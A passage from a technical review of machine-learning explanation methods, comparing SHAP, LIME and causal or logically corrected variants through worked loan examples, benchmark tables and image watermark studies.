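| Owning another car (insurance) | 1 | 4.32 | 3.49 | 2.28 |

CENNET had the best average in seven of the ten tests, but in only one of the three medical ones. LIME found the cause of patient history every time. For the catecholamine level, the 14 candidate features form 364 sets of three, so a random order would rank the correct set about 182nd on average. LIME and SHAP did only slightly better than that.

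These tests don't show whether causes rank above noise, because Isozaki and colleagues included no noise features. The candidates were direct and indirect causes, effects of the outcome, and features that shared a cause with it. CENNET might also keep an effect of the outcome. Every input comes before the neurons in the network's computation, so if the network relies on collection fees, the fees are a direct cause of a neuron's output even though they don't cause the arrears.

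Isozaki and colleagues treat ranking an indirect cause above a direct one as an error, whereas in Ashrafi Asli's fourth scenario the error is ranking a strong indirect cause low. A ranking with job loss at the bottom would therefore do well on the first benchmark and badly on the second. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026), a study of clinical predictions, avoids this choice by comparing the total SHAP score of all the outcome's causes, direct and indirect, with the total score of the other features.

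## Does adding a causal graph correct the ranking?

A causal graph corrects some wrong rankings. It can move credit from a mediator to its root cause, and it keeps credit away from most distractors that the model ignores. But most causal methods still give a high score to a distractor that the model uses, and those that give it zero no longer describe what the model does.

### Observing a feature and setting it

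Conditional SHAP fills in the absent features as if someone had observed the values of the present ones. Causal methods fill them in as if someone had set those values, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as $do(x)$. Learning that a borrower has paid collection fees is a reason to think that the borrower was in arrears, but charging someone the fees does not create past arrears. The value of a set of features becomes

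$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)].$$

Only features downstream of the set ones in the causal graph respond. All others keep their usual distribution.

Suppose job loss lowers income, and the model uses only income. The model adds 4 points of predicted risk for every 1,000 dollars that monthly income falls below average. Losing a job lowers expected monthly income to 1,000 dollars below average. One applicant has lost a job and earns 1,500 dollars a month less than average, so the predicted risk is 6 points above average. Setting only the job loss raises the expected prediction by 4 points, because income responds. Setting only the income raises it by 6, and so does setting both. Job loss adds 4 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is the average, 2. Income adds 6 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its score is 4.

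These are the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, who also split each score into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in output when the feature is set to its actual value and the absent features keep their distribution. The indirect part is the further change when setting the feature shifts that distribution. Here job loss has only an indirect effect and income has only a direct one. Marginal SHAP omits indirect effects, so it gives job loss 0 and income 6.

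Asymmetric Shapley values, proposed earlier by Frye, Feige and Rowat, keep conditional SHAP's way of filling in features but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Job loss then always comes first, so it gets 4 points and income gets the other 2.

The same data could also arise if job loss had no effect on income. Suppose an illness that the form doesn't record causes both. Each cell gives the score for job loss, then the score for income.

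| Method | Job loss lowers income | Illness causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 |
| Conditional SHAP | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Causal Shapley values | 2 and 4 | 0 and 6 |

Only causal Shapley values credit job loss in the first case and not in the second. An analyst can compute them without knowing every arrow in the graph by sorting the features into groups, putting the groups in causal order, and specifying for each group whether its members are correlated because they affect one another or because they share a hidden cause. An analyst who overlooks the illness will pick the wrong column and won't be able to detect the mistake from the data.

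Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on a model's predictions of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., for two days in 2012, one in October and one in December. Both days were about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric Shapley values put most of the weight on the season, and causal Shapley values fell in between.

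The fixed order makes asymmetric values sensitive even to arrows that represent no causal effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is "yes". When the output is 1, each feature has a score of 1/4. If the analyst draws an arrow from the first feature to the second with a causal strength of zero, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second. The first feature then scores the same as an irrelevant one, although the model depends equally on both.

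### Passing credit along a path

Shapley methods become slow with hundreds of features. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, therefore adapt Integrated Gradients, which moves all features together from a baseline to their actual values. Their method splits each feature's movement into a part that its causes explain and a remainder, and passes the credit for the first part to the causes. If the output $F$ depends only on $x_2$, and $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the total change is

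$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha+\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\frac{dx_1}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The first term is the score of $x_2$ and the second that of $x_1$. With the average applicant as the baseline, job loss explains 1,000 of the 1,500 missing dollars, so it gets 4 points and income gets 2, the same as with asymmetric values.

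Causal Integrated Gradients requires a complete causal graph of the features, with every edge directed and no loops, and learns the strength of each edge from data. It can also rank a mediator too low. Michiels and colleagues describe a model that uses two features equally, where the first completely determines the second. Causal Shapley values split the credit three to one in favor of the first, while Causal Integrated Gradients gives the second none. If the second feature is a mediator, a real cause that the model uses then ranks the same as an irrelevant feature.

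### When the model relies on a distractor

All of these methods explain the model's output, and any feature the model uses affects that output. Two other methods take the outcome itself into account.

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, start from do-based scores and multiply each one by

$$\gamma_i=\frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j|W_j|},$$

where $W_i$ is the feature's total effect on the outcome, computed by multiplying the strengths along each causal path and adding up the paths. They then rescale the scores so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. A feature with no causal path to the outcome has $W_i=0$ and gets a score of zero.

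The other method, do-SHAP, can use the outcome instead of the model's output in its value function, $v(S)=E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) prove in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* that a feature then scores zero if it does not cause $Y$ directly or indirectly. They also apply do-SHAP to trained models, but there $Y$ is the prediction and every input is a cause of it, so the proof no longer guarantees a zero score for features that don't cause the real outcome.

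Two earlier examples show the difference. In the first, debt causes arrears, and the model relies on collection fees, which result from the arrears and measure them with an error of 0.1. In the second, the model subtracts overtime from total pay, and savings is the only feature that causes the ability to repay. The table gives the global scores for both when the analyst supplies the correct graph.

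| Method | Debt | Fees | Total pay | Overtime | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.01 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Asymmetric values and Causal Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Causal SHAP | 1.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| do-SHAP applied to the outcome | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Causal Shapley values raise debt's score well above noise, but the fees still rank first. Asymmetric Shapley values and Causal Integrated Gradients give overtime, the suppressor, zero attribution because working more overtime doesn't change the prediction. They correct the fees' score much less, leaving it level with debt's.

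Do-SHAP gives each feature its true causal contribution when it is applied to the outcome. But these scores would be the same for any model, so the bank cannot use them to detect that its predictions depend on the fees column.

Causal SHAP ranks the features correctly, but its scores describe neither the model nor the outcome. Because the fees get a score of zero, the rescaling assigns the entire prediction to debt. If a borrower has slightly less debt than average but very high fees, the model predicts large arrears because of the fees, but Causal SHAP attributes this prediction to the below-average debt.

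Parafita and colleagues also suggest building the model without features that don't cause the outcome. In this example, leaving out the fees lets even marginal SHAP give debt its correct score of 0.80, but the model then explains only half of the variation in arrears instead of more than 99%.

*CAGE* (Breuer, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) uses the do-operator to divide a model's predictive performance among its features. It states that a feature without a causal effect on the outcome scores zero. But the proof assumes that setting such a feature leaves the model's expected error unchanged. This is false for the collection fees, because a model predicts arrears better when they are among its inputs.

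### The coffee test

Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on artificial data in which smoking and stress cause both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, while coffee has no effect on risk:

$$\text{risk}=2\cdot\text{smoking}+1.2\cdot\text{stress}+\text{noise},$$
$$\text{coffee}=2\cdot\text{smoking}+\text{stress}+\text{noise}.$$

For reference scores, they ran SHAP with coffee left out. The printed scores appear to be for one person.

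| Feature | Reference | Causal SHAP | KernelSHAP | Asymmetric values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 | 5.94 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1.91 |
| Coffee | left out | 0.00 | 1.95 | −0.08 |

KernelSHAP ranks coffee above stress, a real cause, and Causal SHAP corrects this. But KernelSHAP may have described the model accurately. The formulas imply that coffee has a correlation of about 0.82 with risk and smoking only 0.72, so a model trained on 800 examples could easily rely on coffee. Causal SHAP would give coffee zero even if the model used only coffee, so the zero confirms that the algorithm found the right graph but provides no information about the model.

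In a second artificial dataset, sleep affects heart disease only through body mass index. The reference score for sleep is 3.64. Causal SHAP gave it 2.24, much closer than KernelSHAP's 0.32. On two medical datasets, Ng and colleagues gave a model its features in order of rank and measured how well it separated patients from healthy people. Causal SHAP's ranking scored 0.859 and 0.627 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and KernelSHAP's scored 0.855 and 0.626. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, and any feature that helps prediction can raise the score, whether or not it causes the disease.

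The weight $\gamma_i$ can also distort the order of real causes. A do-based score already reflects how strong a cause is, and multiplying by $W_i$ counts that strength again. In a linear model with independent causes of equal spread, a cause with a tenth of another's effect gets a hundredth of the other's score, which makes it harder to distinguish from noise. Because $W_i$ is an effect per unit, recording rent in cents instead of dollars would cut its weight a hundredfold relative to the other features, unless the analyst first puts all features on the same scale.

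### A causal version of LIME

*Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) introduces CALIME, which changes how LIME makes its altered copies. CALIME learns a causal graph from the data, alters only features that have no causes in the graph, and recomputes the features that depend on them. In the paper's example, LIME might give a 24-year-old loan applicant a doctorate, while CALIME changes education only when it also changes age.

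Adding a causal graph makes the copies more realistic. On red wine data, their average distance from the nearest real example fell from 0.234 to 0.092. The share of the black box's variation that the linear model explained rose from 49% to 68%. But each method computed this share on its own copies, and CALIME's copies vary in fewer independent ways, which could by itself make them easier to fit.

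Cinquini and Guidotti did not test whether distractors rank low, and CALIME could rank some of them higher than LIME does. LIME gives a feature the model ignores a score near zero because it varies every feature independently. Suppose late electricity bills depend on debt, and the model uses only debt. CALIME's perturbed copies of the input follow the causal graph, which makes the bills almost an exact function of debt, so the regression can assign debt's effect to either feature.

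### Errors in the graph

In practice, the analyst has to draw the graph or learn it from data. Ng and colleagues use the PC algorithm, which tests which features become independent once others are known. These tests cannot always show which way an arrow points. If debt causes arrears and arrears cause fees, then debt and fees are independent once arrears are known. The same is true if fees cause arrears and arrears cause debt, or if arrears cause both. PC would therefore leave both links undirected. Causal SHAP averages the possible effects, including those from the graph in which fees cause arrears, so the fees would get a nonzero score.

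PC could determine that debt causes arrears, rather than the reverse, if the data included a second cause of arrears that is independent of debt, such as medical bills. Debt and medical bills would then be unrelated overall but related among borrowers with the same arrears, which happens only if both arrows point towards arrears. Both of Ng and colleagues' artificial datasets contain such a pair of causes, so they are unusually easy cases for PC.

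Michiels and colleagues measured how much a wrong graph affects the ranking. They simulated the activity of about 2,500 genes, including 48 transcription factors (genes that regulate other genes), and trained a network to predict how far each cell had developed. They scored how well Causal Integrated Gradients ranked the transcription factors that drive development at the top, from 0 for a random order to 100 for a perfect one. With the true graph, it scored 98. The table shows the scores after they damaged the part of the graph that contains these drivers.

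| Damage | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93 | 90 | 70 |
| Reversed | 79 | 62 | 51 |
| False arrows added | 96 | 95 | 94 |

Reversed arrows do the most harm, and PC often cannot determine an arrow's direction. Michiels and colleagues suggest that false arrows do little harm because the method finds no dependence between the features they connect. That would not hold if the features share a hidden cause. In the illness example, a false arrow from job loss to income would look strong in the data and give job loss undeserved credit.

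They also removed one of a feature's two causes from the graph and checked the resulting indirect effects against the correct ones. The median error was 74% to 79%, compared with about 29% when both causes were present. For do-SHAP, Parafita and colleagues report good estimates even with a hidden common cause, but only in a graph where the required effects can still be computed from the observed data. Their method also depends on the analyst knowing where the hidden cause acts.

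The transcription factors sit near the top of the supplied graph, so a method could rank them high without using the network's predictions. To rule this out, Michiels and colleagues looked at cells in six transitions, each driven by its own transcription factors. Causal Integrated Gradients ranked the correct factors high in all six, while DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, did so in two and ordinary Integrated Gradients in none.

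Their test on artificial data is less independent. It compares the scores with how much setting each feature changes the trained model's output, and the method is given the true causal equations. The method ranked root causes almost perfectly with up to 1,000 features, and nearly as well when it had to learn the equations. But a distractor that the model uses also affects the output, so this test would count a high rank for it as correct. Parafita and colleagues likewise compare their estimates with do-SHAP values computed from the true equations. Both tests show that the methods compute their scores as defined, but not whether the definition suits the reader's question.

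### Is every explanation a causal one?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that researchers cannot agree on how to explain models because they neglect the true causal model of the system in question, which would settle their disputes. Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions, ranging from what generates the data to how a decision would have differed with another input, and proves that the true causal model is enough to answer them all. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches what the true causal model predicts.

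The best objection comes from Janzing and colleagues, whose argument for marginal SHAP is also causal but concerns the numbers someone types into a program. The collection fees rank first in the program's causal graph but last in the graph of the borrower's life, where they have no effect on arrears. Karimi recognises both graphs, and uses the borrower's graph for questions about the environment and the program's graph for questions about how the model works. People can therefore agree that explanations are causal and still disagree about where the fees belong in the ranking.

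Some questions involve both graphs. As an example of a question about a decision, Karimi asks how an applicant can change a loan rejection. If the collector waives the fees, the bank's model will predict smaller arrears, although the borrower is still as far behind on payments.

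## Can exact Shapley values rank a logically irrelevant feature first?

Yes, a logically irrelevant feature, meaning one that is never needed for the prediction, can have the largest exact Shapley value. SHAP averages over many inputs besides the one it explains, and the feature may matter for those. In small models, a logically irrelevant feature rarely ranks first, but it more often outranks at least one relevant feature.

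### Minimal sufficient reasons

A *minimal sufficient reason*, which logicians call an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. A feature that belongs to no such set is *logically irrelevant* to the prediction, even if the model uses it for other predictions. Any other feature is *logically relevant*. "Logically irrelevant" is the same as "logically unnecessary" in the earlier list of four senses.

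Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, also examine the minimal sets of features that can change the prediction while all other features stay fixed. A feature appears in at least one of these sets exactly when it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason. A logically irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

### A tree with an irrelevant feature on top

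Marques-Silva and Huang's example is a decision tree with four yes/no features. As an illustration, suppose a bank uses the tree to decide whether to send loan applicants a reminder. It sends one if the applicant applied online and exactly one of three required documents is missing. If two or three are missing, the bank closes the file. Staff handle applications made at a branch.

One applicant applied online and sent all three documents, so the software sends no reminder. The three documents together guarantee this. Knowing that two were sent isn't enough, because the third could be missing, and knowing that the application came in online doesn't help to rule out a reminder. The three documents are therefore the only minimal sufficient reason, and the channel (online or branch) is logically irrelevant.

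Marques-Silva and Huang treat all 16 possible inputs as equally likely. The table gives the expected output, here the chance of a reminder, for every coalition of known features.

| Documents known to be present | Channel unknown | Channel known to be online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

The channel's contribution is the difference between the two columns, which is 3/16, 1/4, 1/4 or 0, depending on how many documents come before it. Each case is equally likely in a random order, so the channel's Shapley value is their average, 11/64 (about 0.172).

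A document's contribution depends on its place in the order:

- In first place, it raises the expected output from 3/16 to 1/4, which adds 1/16.
- In second place, it adds 1/8 if the channel came first and nothing if another document did. The average is 1/24.
- In third place, it subtracts 1/4 if both other documents came before it and nothing otherwise. The average is −1/12.
- In last place, it lowers the expected output from 1/2 to 0.

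The average of the four is −23/192, or about −0.120, so the channel has the largest score in absolute value. The four scores add up to −3/16, which is this applicant's output of 0 minus the average output, as local accuracy requires.

There is no sampling error, because the calculation covers every input and every coalition. The features are independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree. The dummy property still holds, because the model uses the channel for other applicants.

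The channel gets all its credit from coalitions in which at least one document's status is unknown. In those coalitions, learning that the application was submitted online doubles the chance of a reminder. This applicant's documents are all present, but SHAP also averages over cases in which some are missing. The documents' contributions partly cancel because the first one revealed makes a reminder more likely and the last one rules it out.

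Shapley values also divide the documents' credit among three features. If the form recorded the number of missing documents as a single feature, that feature would score −0.28 and the channel 0.09. With ten separate documents instead of three, the channel would score 0.090 and each document −0.010.

Selecting only the features with negative scores, which favor "no reminder", would give the right three. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this solution because the channel plays no part in changing the prediction either. They also surveyed other models and found that the sign of a score often doesn't help.

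### How often does this happen?

The survey covers every possible model with four yes/no features and a yes/no output, except the two whose output never changes. That makes 65,534 models with 16 predictions each.

| Problem | Models with at least one case | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | At most 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | At most 10% |
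| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.6% | At most 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | At most 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.16% |

The percentages of models look more alarming than those of predictions because a model counts as affected if even one of its 16 predictions is bad. The survey also weights every possible model equally, including many that training on real data would never produce, so it can't show how often a bank would encounter the problem.

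Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that for any number of yes/no features from four up, there is a model for which exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature first. Their construction essentially adds more documents to the reminder example. They also give a lower limit on how many models have an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one, but it is very loose. For four features it guarantees one such model, while the survey found 40,448. For five it guarantees 15 out of more than four billion. The proof therefore doesn't establish how common the problem is as the number of features grows.

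These models only output yes or no, but *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives examples with models that predict numbers. In one version of its simplest example, the model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, the model outputs 2 when the second feature is 1 and −2 when the second is 0. For an input with both features at 1, the first feature alone guarantees the output.

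The expected output is 0.5 with neither feature known, 1 with only the first known, 1.5 with only the second known, and 1 with both known. The first feature, the only relevant one, adds 0.5 if it comes first and subtracts 0.5 if it comes second, so its average score is zero. The irrelevant second feature adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores 0.5, the full difference between the output and the expected output. Making the two outputs more extreme raises the irrelevant feature's score without limit.

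Létoffé and colleagues extend the example to models whose output changes at a limited rate as the input changes, and they outline a version for smooth models. For such models, the analyst has to choose a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. The problem persists in smooth models because SHAP still averages over inputs far from the one it explains.

The SHAP software can add errors of its own. An earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), compared SHAP's feature rankings with those from exact Shapley values for 3,200 predictions by decision trees with six to ten features. Only 3.5% of the rankings matched completely, and about 30% had more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order. Some of these errors may involve features with equal exact values, which an estimate orders arbitrarily.

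### Replacing the average with a test

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, keep the Shapley formula but change the value of a coalition:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A feature's score is then the share of all feature orders in which it completes a sufficient set. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure voting power, crediting a voter for turning a losing coalition into a winning one. In the reminder example, whichever document comes last completes the set, so each document scores 1/3 and the channel scores zero. In the two-feature example, the first feature scores 1 and the second scores zero.

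*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) summarises the theory behind corrected scores, which are zero exactly when the feature is logically irrelevant. Changing the numbers assigned to the model's classes can change ordinary SHAP scores but not corrected ones.

In exchange, the corrected scores lose information that a ranking needs. They always add up to one, so they don't show how far a feature moves the prediction or in which direction. They can also hide large differences in strength. In the nine-feature Alberta data, every feature is normally distributed, so its values have no upper or lower limit. If a logistic regression on this data gives the noise feature even a tiny weight, an extreme enough value of that feature can reverse any prediction. Guaranteeing the output then requires fixing all nine features, so each scores 1/9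 and the strongest cause ties with the noise feature. Ordinary SHAP ranks that cause far above the noise.

Computing the corrected scores exactly is hard. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* points out that some families of logical circuits have fast algorithms for ordinary Shapley values, but that deciding whether a feature is logically irrelevant in these circuits is NP-complete. A fast exact algorithm for the corrected scores would also identify irrelevant features, so one can exist for these circuits only if P = NP. As of 2026, Létoffé and colleagues knew of no such algorithm for any kind of model.

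Their software, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the scores from random feature orders. The experiments used settings meant to keep each score within 0.0015 of its exact value with 98.5% probability. An irrelevant feature never completes a sufficient set, so its estimate is exactly zero no matter how few orders nuSHAP samples.

Testing whether a set of features is sufficient is also slow for complex models, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible input. nuSHAP instead checks a sample of inputs. It calls a set sufficient if every input in the sample that matches the applicant on those features also has the same prediction as the applicant. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting explanations are accurate for the sample but may not be for the model.

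This shortcut can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the model approves 80% of the 50 loan applications in the sample, and five of the 50 share the applicant's last digit. If the digit is unrelated to the decisions, there is about a one-in-three chance that the model approved all five. If it did, and the applicant was also approved, nuSHAP would treat the last digit alone as a sufficient reason and give it a positive score, whereas marginal SHAP would give it zero.

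Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets, using 50 predictions from each, or 20 for images of handwritten digits (MNIST). They measured how well the two top-five rankings agreed, giving most weight to the highest ranks. The table shows six of the datasets, with SHAP's features ranked by absolute score.

| Dataset | Features | Model | Average agreement | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
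|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | Decision tree | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Mux6 | 6 | Decision tree | 0.69 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Adult | 14 | Logistic regression | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Spambase | 57 | Nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Coil2000 | 85 | Boosted trees | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 784 | Neural network | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

They conclude that the two rankings are essentially unrelated and that SHAP was misleading in almost every test. The figures for the two smallest datasets contradict the first claim. They were also surprised that agreement never reached 1, but the measure probably could not go that high. With their settings and a cut-off at five features, two identical rankings score 0.97, or 0.94 for Iris, which has only four features. Those are the highest values in their results, so the methods probably agreed completely on some predictions.

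The low figures for larger datasets show that the methods rank features differently, but not which ranking is better, because the comparison treats nuSHAP's ranking as correct. The running times may also make nuSHAP look faster than it is, because it reused samples that SHAP had already drawn.

### Average influence

The best defence of SHAP is that it measures a feature's average influence on the output, which a feature can have without being needed for a particular prediction. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) similarly interprets LIME and SHAP as estimating how reliably a feature value leads to the output across many settings of the other features. The channel does influence reminders in this sense, and its score measures that influence correctly.

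Huang and Marques-Silva reply that advocates of Shapley values promised a score of zero for any feature with no influence on the prediction. That promise holds if "the prediction" means the model's output in general, but fails if it means the answer this applicant received. An applicant who asks why no reminder came is asking about that specific answer, so SHAP's ranking is a poor explanation.

Average influence also depends on the mix of applicants. The channel ranks first when half of all applicants apply online. If that share rose above about 65%, with documents still missing half the time, each document would outrank the channel. The minimal sufficient reason would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on how common each input is.

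Ranking the channel first is reasonable for the model as a whole, even though it is misleading for one applicant. The channel is logically relevant to 11 of the 16 possible predictions, including all those for branch applicants. Its global SHAP score, averaged over all 16 inputs, is 0.19, against 0.09 for each document. The corrected scores also put it first, with 0.44 against 0.19.

### Are top-ranked features necessary or sufficient?

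Researchers have also tested LIME and SHAP on trained models by measuring how necessary and how sufficient each top-ranked feature is for the prediction. A feature is *necessary* to the extent that changing it alone changes the prediction. It is *sufficient* to the extent that holding it fixed keeps the prediction the same when the other features change.

If a bank approves only applicants who have both a steady income and a deposit, each feature is necessary but not sufficient for approval. If either one is enough, then for an applicant who has both, each is sufficient but not necessary. SHAP gives the two features equal scores in both cases, so a reader can't tell from their ranks which rule the bank follows.

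Mothilal and colleagues tested the features by searching for counterfactuals, which are slightly altered inputs that get the opposite prediction. They tested whether a feature was necessary by letting the search alter only that feature, and whether it was sufficient by letting the search alter everything else. On census and German credit data, altering the features outside the top three produced more counterfactuals than altering any of the top three. The search also found counterfactuals easily when it couldn't alter a top-ranked feature. The features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were therefore often neither necessary nor sufficient.

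Part of this result is weak evidence about the quality of the rankings. The features outside the top three can outnumber those in it, which gives the search more ways to succeed. Few models have a single feature that determines the outcome, so even a perfect ranking would often fail the sufficiency test. In hospital data with more than 200 features, however, altering LIME's third-ranked feature reversed more predictions than altering its first, which is harder to explain without faulting the ranking.

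*A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) ran similar tests on models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. The data cover more than 200 drilled sites with 35 attributes each. The paper measured necessity by varying one feature and counting how often the prediction changed. It measured sufficiency by copying a feature's value from one site to sites with the opposite prediction and counting how many of those predictions switched.

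They expected both measures to fall steadily from the first-ranked feature to the last, but in some cases a lower-ranked feature was more necessary or more sufficient than a higher-ranked one. Since the more necessary of two features can be the less sufficient, no single ranking could always match both measures.

LIME and SHAP also disagreed about a random forest that used all the features. LIME ranked one feature first for 25 of 101 test sites, while SHAP ranked it first for 55. The forest classified every training site correctly but only 75% of the test sites, so it had probably fitted some chance patterns. A feature necessary for its predictions may therefore have little to do with oil or gas.

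## Do images and language models show the same errors?

Yes, attribution methods also give distractors high scores in images and text, sometimes for reasons largely unrelated to what the model learned in training. The methods do better when the features are whole passages of a prompt, because a prompt has few passages and removing one still leaves readable text.

### From columns to pixels and words

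A loan form might have twenty features, but a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152, one for each colour value of each pixel, so an explainer can try only a tiny fraction of the coalitions. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes the same difficulty for prompts, where every trial also requires running a large language model. A common solution is to group words into phrases, sentences or paragraphs and score each group as a single feature.

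The pixels in an image also depend heavily on one another, as do the words in a text. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Documents that a search system retrieves for a question tend to repeat one another, so *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls it unrealistic to treat them as independent.

Removing a feature is harder too. To score the sky in a photograph of a camel, an explainer has to replace it, often with a flat colour. The network wasn't trained on pictures like this, so its prediction may change even if the sky is irrelevant to identifying the animal. Deleting random words from text leaves broken sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) fills the gaps with fluent replacements instead, which raised AUROC by 34% to 135% over standard LIME on tasks involving sentiment, toxicity and syntax. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a rise of 135% means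 that standard LIME scored at most 0.43 in at least one comparison, below the 0.5 expected from a random ranking.

Text is also often an effect of the outcome. In *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025) trained a model to predict whether American football fans' team was winning from comments the fans posted during games. LIME and SHAP both linked words such as "terrible" and "worst" to losing. An online comment can hardly affect a game, so practically every word is a distractor, however high it ranks. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi chose this set-up because they wanted to know how fans react to winning and losing.

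### Watermarks on cats and dogs

*Feature salience*, from the group behind XAI-TRIS, tests whether attribution methods can distinguish informative from uninformative features in photographs. The researchers made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top, so the watermark was evidence for a dog. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks.

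They trained neural networks on each version. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on pictures similar to the training ones but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both sets of pictures.

The researchers then ran every network on each test picture twice, with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods. One was Gradient SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. The others were Integrated Gradients, Deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network's layers. For each picture, they divided the average absolute score of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. The table gives this ratio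 for Gradient SHAP and for an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network.

| Network trained on | Watermark in the test picture | No watermark in the test picture |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Watermark equally common in both | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| No watermarks | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Edge filter, no network | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The watermark scored highest in networks trained on images without watermarks. Its score depended little on whether it was informative in training. The researchers measured this effect with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratio that a factor explains.

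| Method | Watermark present or absent | Informative or uninformative in training | Uninformative or absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 33% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 13% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 13% |
| LRP, first version | 67% | 3% | 10% |
| LRP, second version | 54% | 3% | 17% |

The 2% and 3% figures slightly understate the methods' performance because they pool pictures with and without the watermark, and the large difference between those two groups leaves a smaller share for any other factor. Among watermarked pictures, the published means and standard errors imply a share of about 10% for Gradient SHAP. That is still too small to judge from one picture whether a network relies on the watermark.

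A high score for the watermark can also be correct. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had the watermark, so it did disturb their predictions. The networks trained with it equally often on cats and dogs may have learned to subtract it, as a model does with a suppressor. The researchers also used absolute scores. Signed scores might have shown that the watermark pushed only the first group of networks towards "dog".

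The results of another experiment are harder to explain by the networks' behavior. The researchers stored the same pictures with inverted pixel values, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks, which classified about equally well. Gradient SHAP now gave the watermark's area a lower score when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The method multiplies the network's sensitivity to a pixel by the pixel's distance from a baseline, which was zero in this study. A bright watermark is far from zero in the usual encoding but close to it in the inverted one. A different baseline, such as the average picture, might have given different results, but the researchers used only the default settings. Deconvolution and one version of LRP still gave the watermark a higher score after the inversion, which suggests that they respond more to edges than to brightness.

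In a second study, on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, the researchers changed the brightness of whole pictures. Every method except Deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness had been informative in training.

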